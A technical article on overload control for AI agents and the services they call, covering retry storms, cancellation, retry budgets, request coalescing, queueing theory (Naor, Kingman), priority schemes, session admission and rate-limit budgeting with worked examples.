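The pulse left a backlog that would take the engine 182 seconds (1.7 × 107) to process. New calls used 60% of its capacity, so the remaining 40% could clear the backlog in about 455 seconds. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models.

| Retries | Cancellation | Recovery after the pulse | Calls after the pulse that were delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 8–9 minutes | 72–75% |
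| Off | On | 6 minutes | 89–91% |
| On | Off | None | 0% |
| On | On | None | 13–15% |

The other two models also recovered only with retries off. With retries and cancellation both on, they delivered 28% to 38% of the calls.

Without cancellation, the system failed because four attempts per call raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity, which violates the stability condition. The engine kept completing work at nearly full speed, but only for callers who had stopped waiting.

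Recovery also depended on the size of the pulse. A pulse of 1.5 times capacity left a backlog of 54 seconds, and all three models recovered despite retries. At twice capacity the backlog was 107 seconds, close to the timeout, and one model failed to recover. These were single runs, but they fit the earlier examples, in which retries dominated the load only when the wait exceeded the timeout. By the same reasoning, if callers had a 10-minute timeout, this failure would require a backlog of about ten minutes.

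### Why cancellation was not enough

With cancellation on, the engine still accepted attempts at about 2.4 times its capacity but completed them at less than 1% of capacity. Cancellation worked as designed, and every abort recorded in the detailed traces came within half a second of the caller leaving.

The likely explanation is the order of the queue. The engine served attempts in order of arrival. While attempts arrived faster than it could process them, the wait grew until it reached about 120 seconds, the point at which callers left. From then on, an attempt that reached the front of the queue was already close to its timeout. The measured queue length was within 2% of the arrival rate times 120 seconds, consistent with Little's law.

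If the engine started a retry at all, it typically did so less than half a second before the timeout. A call took about 4.5 seconds even when the engine was lightly loaded, so these retries had too little time to finish. The engine began reading the long input, then aborted the work when the caller timed out. The next retry joined the back of the queue up to three seconds later.

Of all the input tokens the engine computed, 79% to 85% were for executions it later aborted (an execution is the engine's work on one attempt). With default settings, about half of the aborted work was in steps the engine had already sent to the processor and could not recall. Smaller steps reduced that share to about a quarter and raised delivery from about 14% to 23%, but service still did not recover. Retries could not reuse the aborted work, because the only part of their input in the cache was a 2,000-token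 opening that all calls shared.

An operator might not notice the waste, because the engine's input-token counter records a call only when the first token of the answer appears. In the traced runs, the counter left out between a third and a half of the work, so an autoscaler that relied on it would have greatly underestimated the engine's load.

### Refusing retries or joining them to running work

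Zhang and Wang then tested controls that keep retries from adding work. In one, a proxy in front of the engine enforced a retry budget by refusing retries above 10% of first attempts in the past minute. At a load of 0.6, the stability condition allows any retry ratio β below 67%, so 10% left a wide margin.

Another method Zhang and Wang tried was coalescing, in which the proxy attaches a retry to the execution already waiting or running for the same call. The caller receives that execution's answer from the beginning, and the engine does the work once. Coalescing works only if the first execution has not been cancelled, so they also tried deferred cancellation, which waits 10 seconds after the last caller leaves before stopping the work.

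The table compares the controls that restored service on Qwen2.5-7B with a run that had none. Its last column covers calls that arrived during the pulse.

| Control | Cancellation | Recovered | Pulse calls delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Off | Yes | 51–54% |
| Retry budget | Immediate | Yes | 51–53% |
| Coalescing | Off | Yes | 100% |
| Coalescing | After 10 seconds | Yes | 100% |
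| Engine queue capped at 100 | Off | Yes | 41% |
| Proxy capped at 100, newest first | Immediate | Yes | 93–94% |

The retry budget helped later callers but not those already in the pulse. With coalescing, every call got an answer, but nearly half of the pulse calls waited more than 120 seconds.

Queue caps gave mixed results. A cap of 100 in the engine restored service as quickly as the definition of recovery allowed, but callers ran out of attempts on 477 calls in each run. A cap of 338, about as many calls as the engine could process in 120 seconds, restored service in only half the runs. At the proxy, a cap of 100 did not restore service when attempts ran in order of arrival, even if the proxy refused attempts predicted to miss their timeout. The same cap restored service when the newest attempts went first, probably because they had the most time left.

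Combining coalescing with immediate cancellation brought the failure back. The engine aborted more than 6,000 executions per run, so retries never had a running execution to join. Delaying cancellation by 10 seconds solved this, because callers waited at most 3 seconds before retrying. The proxy never canceled anything in those runs, so the experiment did not test how well the delay works when callers leave for good.

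The order of the checks also mattered when Zhang and Wang combined a retry budget with coalescing. When the proxy applied the budget first, it refused more than 1,100 retries per run, over half of them for calls whose execution was still alive. When it looked for an existing execution first, it refused no retries and delivered every call.

Of 137 runs, 80 recovered, and in all 80 the proxy created new executions at a rate below the engine's capacity. The number of attempts separated recovered from unrecovered runs less clearly. In the stability condition, β should therefore count only retries that create new work. Coalescing joined at least 99% of retries to existing executions, which kept β near zero without refusing any requests.

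### When an agent needs every answer

The best control depends on whether a late answer is better than none. For calls that arrived at least two minutes after the pulse, a retry budget with cancellation delivered 99% within 120 seconds, while coalescing with deferred cancellation delivered 89% in that time and the rest late. A person waiting at a screen may prefer the retry budget, since a late answer is often useless.

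An agent usually cannot continue without the answer to a call, so one lost call can waste a whole session. With the retry budget and no cancellation, about 83% of calls made after the pulse ever got an answer. If an agent needed ten such answers in a row and each call succeeded independently, only 16% of sessions would get all ten. Adding cancellation raises the chance per call to about 99%, and more than 90% of sessions would then get all ten. But only about half of the calls made during the pulse got an answer under the budget, with or without cancellation. An agent that needs every answer is therefore better off with coalescing and a timeout long enough to accept late answers.

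Refusing a call also saves less if the agent's framework or model repeats it. The proxy would count the repeated call as a first attempt, so it would increase λ without counting against the retry budget. Zhang and Wang's simulated callers gave up permanently after four attempts, and new calls arrived on schedule whether or not earlier ones had finished. Real agents may send more calls after a refusal, or fewer while they wait for earlier calls to finish.

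Coalescing requires the proxy to match attempts that belong to the same call, and many agents do not yet provide the information it needs. OpenAI's Python library, for example, numbers its retries but does not attach an identifier for the call. A developer can add an identifier in a header, which the library then repeats with every retry. If there are several proxies, they must also share records, or each retry must reach the proxy that handled the first attempt.

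Coalescing combines repeated requests that share an identifier into one execution. If each library call gets its own identifier, coalescing misses the framework's retries, so the framework would have to reuse one identifier for every attempt at the same model call. When the model repeats a failed tool call with different arguments, the earlier execution may no longer give the right answer. Coalescing can therefore absorb retries by the library and the framework, but an operator still needs a cap on actions to limit repeats by the model.

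## Which work to accept when not all of it fits

Retry budgets limit repeated work, but first attempts alone can exceed a service's capacity, and some must then wait or fail. With admission control, a loaded system accepts, delays or refuses each action before work on it starts. Load shedding is the wider practice of refusing or dropping work, including work already queued, so that the rest can finish in time.

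### Room and permission

An admission check tests whether the system has room for an action now, while a permission check tests whether the agent is allowed to take that action at all. An agent with permission to restart a server may still have to wait while ten other restarts run, and an agent without permission to delete data from a database can't do so even when the database is idle.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) uses "admission control" for the second kind of check. The protocol verifies an agent's identity, its token for the action and current policy, then admits the action, denies it or refers it for review. Fernandez modelled this on Kubernetes, which runs software on clusters of machines and passes every request through a series of checks before acting on it. In one test, an agent sent 500 requests, each acceptable by itself. A checker without memory approved all 500,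 while the protocol, which tracks an agent's recent actions, let only two run without review. Although this resembles the effect of an action budget, the protocol scores risk and would treat the 500 requests the same way whether the service behind it was idle or overloaded.

A service should return different errors when it refuses an action for lack of permission and when it refuses one for lack of capacity. An agent without permission will still lack it a few seconds later, so a retry wastes a call, but capacity may free up quickly. If the service returns the same error for both, agents will retry actions that can't succeed and abandon ones that only needed to wait.

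A service can also have room for one action but not another. In *Svalinn*, Pardeshi, Song and Saeed criticise overload controllers that treat a server as a single queue, because they react to the most congested resource and leave the others underused. For example, such a controller may reject an agent's quick read from memory because other calls are waiting for a locked table.

### Why callers overfill a queue

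Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, showed that callers who each act in their own interest make a queue too long for their common good. The argument has five premises:

1. Calls arrive at random at rate λ, and one server completes them at rate μ, as in the M/M/1 model.
2. Every completed call brings its caller the same reward, R.
3. Every second in the system costs each caller the same amount, C.
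4. An arriving caller sees the queue and either joins it or leaves, and leaving costs nothing.
5. It makes sense to add up the callers' gains, either because one owner controls them all or because money can move between them.

A caller who finds i calls in the system expects to spend (i + 1)/μ seconds there, so joining is worthwhile if R is at least (i + 1)C/μ. Callers therefore keep joining until the system holds Rμ/C calls, rounded down. Each caller considers its own delay but ignores the delay it causes for everyone who arrives before the queue next empties. The limit therefore does not depend on λ, even though an extra call delays more callers when λ is high.

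Suppose the reward is 10, each second costs 1, and the server completes one call a second. Callers then join until the system holds ten calls. If calls also arrive at one a second and the operator caps the system at n calls, every number from 0 to n is equally likely. The server accepts a share n/(n + 1) of the calls and holds n/2 on average, so the total gain per second is

10n/(n + 1) − n/2.

The total gain is 4.09 with n = 10 and 6 with n = 4. Lowering the cap increases the share of calls refused from 9% to 20%, but it raises the total gain by 47% because accepted calls spend 2.5 seconds in the system instead of 5.5. The same calculation for other loads gives the following results.

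| Offered load | Gain per second when callers choose | Best cap | Gain per second with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 | 5 | 4.02 |
| 100% | 4.09 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 200% | 0.99 | 2 | 7.14 |

Hassin and Haviv point out in *To Queue or Not to Queue* that a charge can help even when average demand is below capacity, because random bursts still form queues. At half load, though, the improvement is only 0.3%. At double load without a charge, callers each spend about nine seconds to earn a reward worth ten seconds.

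A toll can replace the cap. At full load, with a toll of 5.5, a caller who finds three calls ahead gains 0.5 by joining and one who finds four would lose 0.5, so the system never holds more than four calls. The money has to return to the callers or serve some other useful purpose. Naor also showed that a toll collector who cares only about revenue tends to charge too much. Here the collector would charge 8, which limits the system to two calls and cuts the total gain to 5.67.

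### How far the argument applies to agents

The fifth premise fits well when one company's agents call that company's own database. It may not fit when agents from different companies share a provider, because there is no common measure for comparing one company's delay with another's. Prices can partly provide that measure. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices for users with different delay costs, under which the users' own choices of traffic and priority maximise total value. A provider that sets prices for profit may choose different ones. *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* (1975) found that when callers value time differently, the most profitable toll can be higher than, lower than or equal to the toll that maximises total value.

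The third premise fails in another way, because an agent takes delay into account only if its software assigns a cost to waiting. Otherwise, C is zero in its decision and it will join a queue of any length, even though its owner still loses by the delay. Such agents overfill a queue more than Naor's callers do. A toll deters them only if their software counts it against a budget, but a cap works regardless. If delay harms nobody, as with a batch of reports due the next morning, Naor's argument gives no reason to refuse work, and the remaining reasons for a cap are timeouts, retries and memory.

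The fourth premise is the least realistic. Agents seldom see the queue, and a refused agent may come back a second later or lose a whole session's work. The assumption of random arrivals matters less, because *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* reaches the same conclusion for a wider range of arrival patterns. Naor's reasoning therefore supports a cap on queue length below what callers would tolerate, but his formulas cannot determine that cap for a real service.

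*Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue* (Haviv and Oz, 2015) proposes several ways operators can also regulate a queue without charging money. *Rajomon* (Xing, Giannoukos and colleagues) extends the market idea to applications made of many small services.

### Refusing early or timing out late

Refusing an action at once lets the caller go elsewhere and usually takes little of the service's capacity. If the action times out instead, the caller has waited the whole period while holding memory and a connection.

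Google gives an example of how requests that hang do more damage than requests that fail immediately. A front end has 1,000 worker threads and handles 1,000 requests a second, each taking a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Part of the database then becomes unreachable, and 5% of requests hang until their deadline of 100 seconds. By Little's law, those requests alone would occupy 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads. The front end runs out of threads and can handle only about 20% of its traffic. If the database returned an error immediately, the other 95% of requests would succeed.

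The simplest way to refuse work early is to keep the queue short. If there are ten queued requests per thread and each takes a tenth of a second to process, a request that joins the full queue takes 1.1 seconds. For steady traffic, Google recommends a queue no longer than half the number of threads, and Gmail's servers often have no queue. But when requests arrive in a burst, a short queue refuses some that a longer one would hold. If an agent sends 12 parallel reads to an idle server with four threads and two places in the queue, the server refuses six of them.

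Refusing calls also uses capacity. Suppose a service can answer 100 calls a second and receives 300. It answers 78 a second if a refusal uses a tenth as much capacity as an answer, but only 14 if a refusal uses three tenths as much. *Handling Overload* warns that refusing a simple memory lookup can take nearly as much work as performing it. Google's clients therefore start blocking their own calls when a server has recently refused many.

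A deadline check removes calls that have become useless while they waited. If a caller allows 10 seconds and its request reaches a thread after 11, the server drops it. Google recommends repeating the check before each stage of the work and passing the remaining time down the chain. If a server has 30 seconds for a request and spends 7 before calling a second server, it gives that server 23. The check works only if the deadline matches how long the answer is useful. An agent that could use a late answer should set a long deadline, or the service will drop work the agent still needs.

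Deadline checks do little to change the order in which calls are served. Suppose a service completes 100 calls a second, receives 120, and callers wait at most 5 seconds. If the service takes calls in order of arrival, almost every call reaches the front close to its deadline, as in Zhang and Wang's tests. If it takes the newest call first, about 100 callers a second get prompt answers, while the other 20 wait until they time out. Google suggests using newest-first order during overload, or CoDel (controlled delay), an algorithm that drops requests when waiting times stay high.

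Newest-first service lets calls that have already waited fail in favor of newer ones. It also rewards retries, because a new copy of a call is served before the original. And it spreads the failures over all sessions, so if one call in six fails, few agents will finish a long task.

### Reserving room for urgent work

The methods so far do not account for a call's purpose. This became a problem for telephone engineers when calls that had been rerouted from busy routes crowded out calls that had no other path. Their remedy was trunk reservation, which refuses the less important calls when only a few lines are free.

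The same rule works for a concurrency limit. Suppose a service has ten slots and each action holds one slot for an average of one second. Ordinary actions arrive at random at 11 a second, and urgent ones at random at one a second. Refused actions are not retried. The service accepts ordinary actions only while more than r slots are free, and urgent actions while any slot is free.

| Slots in reserve, r | Urgent actions refused | Ordinary actions refused | Actions completed per second |
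|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 38% | 7.8 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 52% | 6.3 |

Reserving one slot for urgent actions cuts the number refused by almost 90% and reduces the service's output by 7%. It works so well because urgent actions can take any free slot, and the rule only stops ordinary actions from taking the last one. If the operator instead restricted urgent actions to a single dedicated slot, half of them would fail.

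The protection depends on urgent work staying rare. If every team marks its agents' actions as urgent, all the refusal rates return to 30%. Operators therefore have to control who can mark actions as urgent.

Google assigns each request one of four levels of criticality. The top two cover requests whose failure users would notice, and Google expects services to have enough capacity for all of them. The third is the default for batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later, and the fourth is for work that may often fail. When a customer exceeds its quota, a server refuses requests at one level only if it is already refusing all requests at lower levels. Google's software sets the level close to the user and copies it to every request that results. Sub-agents and their tool calls should likewise inherit the level of the original task. Otherwise an urgent task can wait for a sub-agent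 that the service treats as unimportant.

A task's criticality is separate from how quickly it must finish. Search suggestions that appear while a person types are useful only if they arrive quickly, but Google can drop them with little harm. A nightly backup can wait for hours, but it must eventually run.

### How strict priority starves the rest

Under strict priority, a server handles ordinary calls only when no urgent ones are waiting. Suppose the earlier M/M/1 server, which can complete 10 calls a second, spends 60% of its capacity on urgent calls and 30% on ordinary ones. Without priorities, every call takes 1 second on average. If urgent calls can interrupt ordinary ones, urgent calls average 0.25 seconds and ordinary calls average 2.5 seconds.

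If urgent traffic then rises to 80%, urgent calls still take only half a second. Ordinary calls need 30% of the capacity but get only 20%, so their backlog grows by one call every second. At 100% urgent traffic, ordinary work stops. An operator who watches only the urgent calls may not notice the growing backlog.

A guaranteed minimum for each class prevents this. If 10% of capacity were reserved for ordinary calls, one would still finish each second even when urgent calls filled the rest. Another remedy is to serve calls in order of arrival time, but with a fixed penalty added to the arrival times of ordinary calls, much as Basin does with large sessions. Urgent calls that arrive much later then can't overtake ordinary ones. Both remedies slow some urgent calls during the worst overloads.

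### Tasks that need several calls

Ranking work by type doesn't determine which calls to refuse within a type. Refusing calls at random works badly when a task needs more than one. *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the Chinese messaging app. Suppose a service can handle C calls a second and receives 2C, two for each task. If it refuses half at random, each task has a 0.5 × 0.5 chance of having both calls accepted, so only 0.25C tasks succeed each second. The same capacity could complete 0.5C tasks if the service accepted or refused each task's two calls together.

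WeChat's system, DAGOR, gives each user's request two priorities, and all the calls that follow from it inherit them. The first depends on the type of action. Logging in ranks highest, and payments rank above messages. The second is computed from the user's identity by a formula that changes every hour. An overloaded service refuses calls below a priority cutoff and raises the cutoff to shed more load. Because calls for the same task share priorities, they tend to succeed or fail together. The service also sends its cutoff to the services that call it, which then stop sending calls it would refuse. In tests with two calls per task, DAGOR's success rate was about 50% higher than that of two earlier methods, one of them CoDel.

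Zhou and colleagues first based the second number on the login session. Users discovered that logging out and in again gave them a new number, which might be better, and the extra logins added load. An agent framework that restarts failed sessions could have the same effect by accident. Priority should therefore be based on the user or the original task, which stay the same after a restart. The hourly change spreads rejections across users, but an agent that works for several hours could lose its priority halfway through.

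### Admitting the session instead of the call

An agent's session may need dozens of calls in a row to succeed. Suppose sessions of 40 calls each arrive at twice the rate a service can handle, the service refuses excess calls at random, and a session fails at its first refusal. Because failed sessions send no more calls, the service has to refuse only about 4% of calls. Even so, 79% of sessions fail, and they account for 57% of the calls the service completes. If the service instead refused half the sessions at their first call, the other half would all finish.

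Late refusals waste the most work, because calls use more tokens as a session goes on. In the earlier example of a session with 50 calls and about 3 million input tokens, a refusal at call 41 discards the results of nearly 2 million tokens, while a refusal at the first call discards nothing.

*Session-Based Admission Control* (Cherkasova and Phaal, 2002) demonstrated the effect for online shops by simulating a web server that could handle 1,000 requests a second. At twice that load, the server spent only about 15% of its busy time on sessions that finished, and at three times, less than 7%. Long sessions were the least likely to finish. When sessions averaged 50 requests, the ones that finished under triple load averaged 13. On a real shopping site, the sessions that ended in a purchase were about 2.5 times as long as the others, so an overloaded server would drop buyers more often than other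 visitors.

They propose measuring the server's utilisation every second or so and, when it is above a threshold, refusing new sessions while continuing to serve those already admitted. Refusing whole sessions also limits the work spent on refusals. If a refusal takes as much work as an average request, then at twice the load the server can handle, refusals use 25% of capacity when sessions have 5 requests but only 2% when they have 50.

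Agents lose work in the same way. *HiveMind* was partly a response to an incident in which three of 11 coding agents failed with connection errors after each had used about 45,000 tokens. In a simulation of the incident, *HiveMind* lost nine of the 11 agents when it only capped the number of calls in progress. It lost seven with every control except retries, and none with all its controls. A cap on calls does not protect a session from errors partway through. Either something has to hold and retry the failed call, or the service has to start fewer sessions.

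Model servers usually admit work in even smaller units. According to *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026), common serving software accepts a call if there is enough memory for its next step, without reserving any for the rest of the answer or the session's later calls. *CONCUR* (2026) makes this decision for each agent instead of each call, so the server can limit the combined memory of all active agents.

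A provider that wants to choose which sessions to accept must know which calls belong to the same session. *SMetric* (2026) had to reconstruct the sessions in two large production traces from a commercial coding agent because the requests carried no session identifier. An agent's operator doesn't have this difficulty when choosing which sessions to start, because it launches them.

Admission by session also reacts slowly. Each accepted session brings calls for minutes or hours, so a burst of new sessions can commit the service to more work than it can handle before utilisation has crossed the threshold. This may be why Lu, Smirni and colleagues, in *AWAIT*, found threshold-based session admission ineffective under bursty traffic. When calls are independent, admission by call avoids this delay and wastes no work.

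### When long sessions hold their places

Zhou and colleagues object that session-based schemes favour long sessions. Suppose a service can run 20 sessions at once, and nine in ten sessions last 5 minutes while the tenth lasts 2 hours, for an average of 16.5 minutes. The long sessions occupy 73% of the places, and the service can finish about 73 sessions an hour, compared with 240 if all were short. A person with a five-minute task may have to wait for someone else's much longer session to finish.

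Some of that occupancy is useful work that has to be done eventually. The objection is strongest for sessions that hold a place while doing little, such as when an agent is waiting for a test suite or a person's reply. Lu and colleagues found that such a session's history still takes up cache, even though the session sends no calls. Hewlett-Packard's product based on Cherkasova and Phaal's method ended a session when the client had sent nothing for a set time. For agents, that limit would have to be longer than the longest tool call, or the service would end healthy sessions mid-test.

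A cap on total actions limits how long a runaway session can keep its place. To protect short tasks, an operator can apply the reservation rule again and refuse long sessions once only a few places remain. The operator then needs an estimate of each session's length at the start, and an agent's owner has a reason to give a low one. The operator can enforce the estimate by making it the session's cap, but a session that reaches the cap just before finishing then loses all its work.

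## Calculating a budget from a system's capacity

Suppose a database can complete 1,000 requests a second. People and ordinary software send it 500 a second, and 100 agents share as much of the remaining capacity as is safe to use. The operator must choose a rate limit and a burst size for each agent, and know what would make those limits fail.

### A target utilisation from a delay goal

The M/M/1 formula gives the wait at each level of utilisation, but only for one kind of random traffic. In the early 1960s the British mathematician John Kingman found an approximation that covers many more patterns of arrivals and service times:

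wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × service time.

- The wait is the average time before the server starts on a request.
- ρ is utilisation, and the service time is the average time the server spends on one request.
- c_a² measures how irregular the arrivals are. It is the variance of the gaps between arrivals, divided by the square of the average gap. Evenly spaced arrivals give 0, the independent arrivals of the M/M/1 model give 1, and bursts give more.
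- c_s² is the same measure for service times. It is 0 if every request takes equally long.

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply the formula to people who review AI-written work. They note that the formula becomes exact as utilisation approaches 100% and is reasonably accurate at moderate loads.

The table shows the effect of bursts when c_s² is 1. The last column gives the highest utilisation that keeps the average wait within 12 service times.

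| c_a² | Wait at 70% utilisation, in service times | Highest utilisation for a wait of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 92% |
| 2.25 | 3.8 | 88% |
| 9 | 11.7 | 71% |
| 25 | 30 | 48% |

At the same utilisation, raising c_a² from 1 to 9 makes the average wait five times as long. If the example database handles one request at a time, taking 1 millisecond each, a goal of a 12-millisecond average wait allows 92% utilisation with calm traffic (c_a² = 1) but only about 70% with bursty traffic (c_a² = 9). Near full load, waits follow an exponential distribution, so with an average of 11.7 milliseconds, about one request in 100 waits more than 54 milliseconds.

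A c_a² of 9 is plausible for agents. It arises, for example, when requests come in batches at random moments and the batch sizes vary widely around an average of five (a geometric distribution). For this case an exact calculation is possible, and it gives a wait of 15.7 service times at 70% utilisation, a third more than the formula. Kingman also proved an upper limit, which Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues*, restate:

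wait ≤ (variance of gaps + variance of service times)/(2 × average gap × (1 − ρ)).

Here the limit is 22.6 service times. The approximation is good enough for a first budget, but a load test should check it.

Uneven service times lengthen the wait in the same way. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, recorded a coding session in which installing a package took 171 times as long as the quickest command. If one request in 100 takes 100 times as long as the others, c_s² is about 25, and the wait at 70% utilisation is 30 times the average service time, even without bursts of arrivals. In another test, a service that prepares text for searching answered short queries in 5.6 milliseconds when they were alone in the queue, but took 200 milliseconds when they shared it with long documents. Separate queues for short and long requests would avoid much of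 this delay.

### Many servers

Most databases work on many requests at once. For m servers that each complete μ requests a second, *5G Infrastructure Network Slicing* gives the approximation

wait ≈ (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × C/(mμ − λ),

where λ is the arrival rate and C is the probability that all m servers are busy, given by a formula of Erlang's. At 70% utilisation, C is 70% for one server, 22% for ten and 1% for 50. If the total capacity stays at 1,000 requests a second and c_a² is 9, the wait falls from 11.7 milliseconds with one server to 3.7 with ten and 0.2 with 50. Each request then takes 10 or 50 milliseconds to process instead of 1.

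These figures are optimistic for agents because Erlang's calculation assumes independent arrivals, and bursts fill all the servers more often than independent arrivals do. There is also no simple exact rule. Li and Goldberg cite a proof that two services with the same averages and variances can have very different waits. Treating the database as a single fast server usually overstates the wait, so it is the more cautious choice for a budget.

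### Estimating how bursty the traffic is

An operator can calculate c_a² from a log of arrival times, but published measurements suggest that a single figure is unreliable. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) uses 2.25 to imitate production LLM traffic. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) cites a 213-day record of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, in which the value changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. *FineServe* (2026) found that a model fitted to the gaps between arrivals does not reproduce clusters of simultaneous requests, so an operator should also count arrivals in very short intervals.

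Slow swings in traffic are easier to miss. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that traffic to most models on one platform was bursty, and that busy periods tended to follow busy periods. Suppose the example database alternates between an hour at 500 requests a second and an hour at 900. Over the whole day, the average rate is 700 and c_a² is only 1.2, which suggests a wait of 2.5 service times. The actual average wait is 6.1, because most requests arrive in the busy hours, when the wait is 9. *Ross's second conjecture and supermodular stochastic ordering* (2022) recounts a proof that, for a given mix of arrival rates, very slow changes produce the longest average wait. The rate in the formula should therefore come from the busiest period, not the whole day.

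Throughput is a poor indicator of these problems. In a test of *EAServe* (2026), a system for models that read images as well as text, raising c_a² from 1 to 4 cut throughput by only 3%. Lowering it to 0.25 left throughput unchanged but shortened the slowest 1% of waits for a first token by 35%.

The choice of c_a² has a large effect on the agents' budget. In the example, only the agents are bursty, and the other traffic may have a c_a² of 1. According to *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion* (2020), the variability of a mixture of independent streams is the average of their variabilities, weighted by rate. This gives the mixture a c_a² of about 4, which raises the target to 82% and the agents' budget to about 320 requests a second. Using a c_a² of 9 for all traffic gives a target of 70% and a budget of 200 requests a second. The lower budget is safer because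 agents' bursts may coincide and the approximation can understate the wait.

### The rate for each agent

At a target of 70%, the database should receive at most 700 requests a second. Other traffic takes 500, so 200 remain for the agents, retries included. With a retry budget of 10%, every 100 first attempts can become 110 requests. The agents can therefore make 200/1.1, or about 181, first attempts a second, which is 1.8 each.

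The right refill rate for a token bucket depends on what the bucket counts. If it counts every request, it can refill at 2 permits a second, with a separate cap on retries. If it counts only first attempts, it should refill at 1.8. If it counts tool calls before the framework and library add their retries, and each call can become nine requests as in the earlier example, the safe rate is 0.22 tool calls a second per agent.

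The allowance covers only the agents' retries. If other callers also retry up to 10% of their requests, they can add 50 requests a second and raise utilisation to 75%.

### The burst size

The delay bound for token buckets is the total bucket size divided by the capacity available to the agents. In the worst case, the database serves other traffic first, which leaves 500 requests a second for agents. If the operator accepts a delay of 0.4 seconds, the buckets can hold 0.4 × 500 = 200 permits in total, or two per agent. If the database serves all requests in order of arrival and the other traffic is steady, the longest delay with the same buckets is 0.2 seconds.

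If an agent with two permits tries to read eight files at once, two reads start immediately and the other six have to wait or fail. The operator can deal with this in three ways.

| Burst rule | Longest delay at the database | Start of a lone agent's eighth read |
|---|---|---|
| Two permits each, with the other reads held back | 0.4 s | after 3 s |
| Eight permits each | 1.6 s | immediately |
| A shared pool of 200 permits | 0.4 s | immediately, if the pool has enough |

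Holding reads back forces the agent to make them one at a time. This protects the database without risk, but adds two minutes to a session with 40 such batches. The delay may be smaller for model calls, which often run in sequence anyway. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.7 million model requests on a large agent platform. When one request led to several others, only 0.225% of the pairs of follow-up requests overlapped. This figure does not cover tool calls such as file reads.

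Larger buckets are reasonable if callers can tolerate the longer delay. With a timeout of 5 seconds, a worst-case delay of 1.6 seconds would not by itself cause retries. DynamoDB, Amazon's hosted database, allows much larger bursts. Each partition (a portion of a table) can save up to 300 seconds of unused capacity for later, according to AWS's *DynamoDB burst and adaptive capacity*. At 2 permits a second, 300 seconds would give each agent 600 permits, and if all 100 agents spent them at once, the agents' database would need two minutes to catch up. Amazon's *Lessons learned from 10 years of DynamoDB* explains that the partitions on a machine seldom all use their allotted capacity at the same time, so a burst in one can use capacity that others leave idle.

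A shared pool also lets agents use idle permits but keeps the total at 200. It lets 25 agents send eight reads each at the same moment. If agents send batches of eight independently and together use 90% of the 200 requests a second, the pool runs short for fewer than 1% of batches. However, one runaway agent can empty the pool, so each agent still needs its own limit. The limiter also needs a counter that all the agents share.

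### Overselling the budget

Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, a test or a person, so an operator can promise them more in total than the database can supply. Suppose each agent uses the database a tenth of the time, independently of the others. On average, 10 of the 100 are active at once, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. More than 19 are active 0.2% of the time, or about three minutes a day. The operator could therefore divide the 200 requests a second among 19 agents instead of 100, which gives each about five times as much.

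Telephone and data networks rely on the same calculation. A question in the University of Cambridge's *Computer Science Tripos Part IB* (2016) describes a link that can carry ten users at once. If 40 users share it and each transmits a tenth of the time, more than ten are active only 0.15% of the time.

Larger groups allow more overselling, because random variation in total demand grows more slowly than its average. *Minimizing Bottleneck Overload Risk in Online Edge Task Placement under Workload Uncertainty* (2026) describes this effect on cloud servers, where the spare capacity needed per job shrinks as more jobs share a machine. The gains below are for agents that are active a tenth of the time.

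| Agents | Average number active | Number exceeded at most 0.2% of the time | Possible budget, relative to an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 128 | 7.8 times |

Real agents may be active more than a tenth of the time. Chang and colleagues examined a day of production traffic and found that the median coding session spent 20% of its lifetime running a model or a tool and was idle the rest. If 100 agents are each active 20% of the time, up to 32 may be active at once, and the possible gain falls to about three times. Only some of that activity involves any one database, so the operator has to measure how often agents use the service being budgeted.

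### When agents act together

The calculation assumes that agents are active independently of one another, but agents share schedules, users and tools. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of the daytime level. If day and night are equally long, agents that are active 10% of the time on average are active about 17% of the time during the day. More than 19 of the 100 agents are then active at once for about a quarter of the daytime, instead of three minutes a day.

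Automated tasks can also start together. *A Year in LLM Serving* found that users of one popular model became active in clusters, possibly because related accounts or coordinated applications were calling it. Even a weak correlation between agents makes a large group's activity much more variable. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 3 to 7.3, and the average plus three standard deviations rises from 19 to 32.

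Overselling can still work when demand is predictable. *Coach* (2025) found that most virtual machines in a cloud had peaks at consistent times of day. Placing machines with different peak times together could ideally save about 18% of memory and 34% of processor capacity. An operator could likewise schedule agents' batch work at night.

An outage makes agents act at the same time even when they aren't scheduled to. Suppose the database is unreachable for five minutes. Each agent works until it needs the database, so by the end nearly all 100 are waiting. When the database returns, they can all resume at once. If each has an oversold budget of 10 requests a second, together they may send 1,000, and other traffic adds 500. That is 500 requests a second more than the database can process, so a backlog builds. After ten seconds, the backlog takes 5 seconds to process, so calls with a 5-second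 timeout begin to fail and their callers retry.

This risk would not show up in ordinary statistics. If agents act independently 99% of the time and all at once in the remaining 1%, their average activity rises only from 10% to 10.9%. A few weeks of normal operation may also pass without all the agents acting at once.

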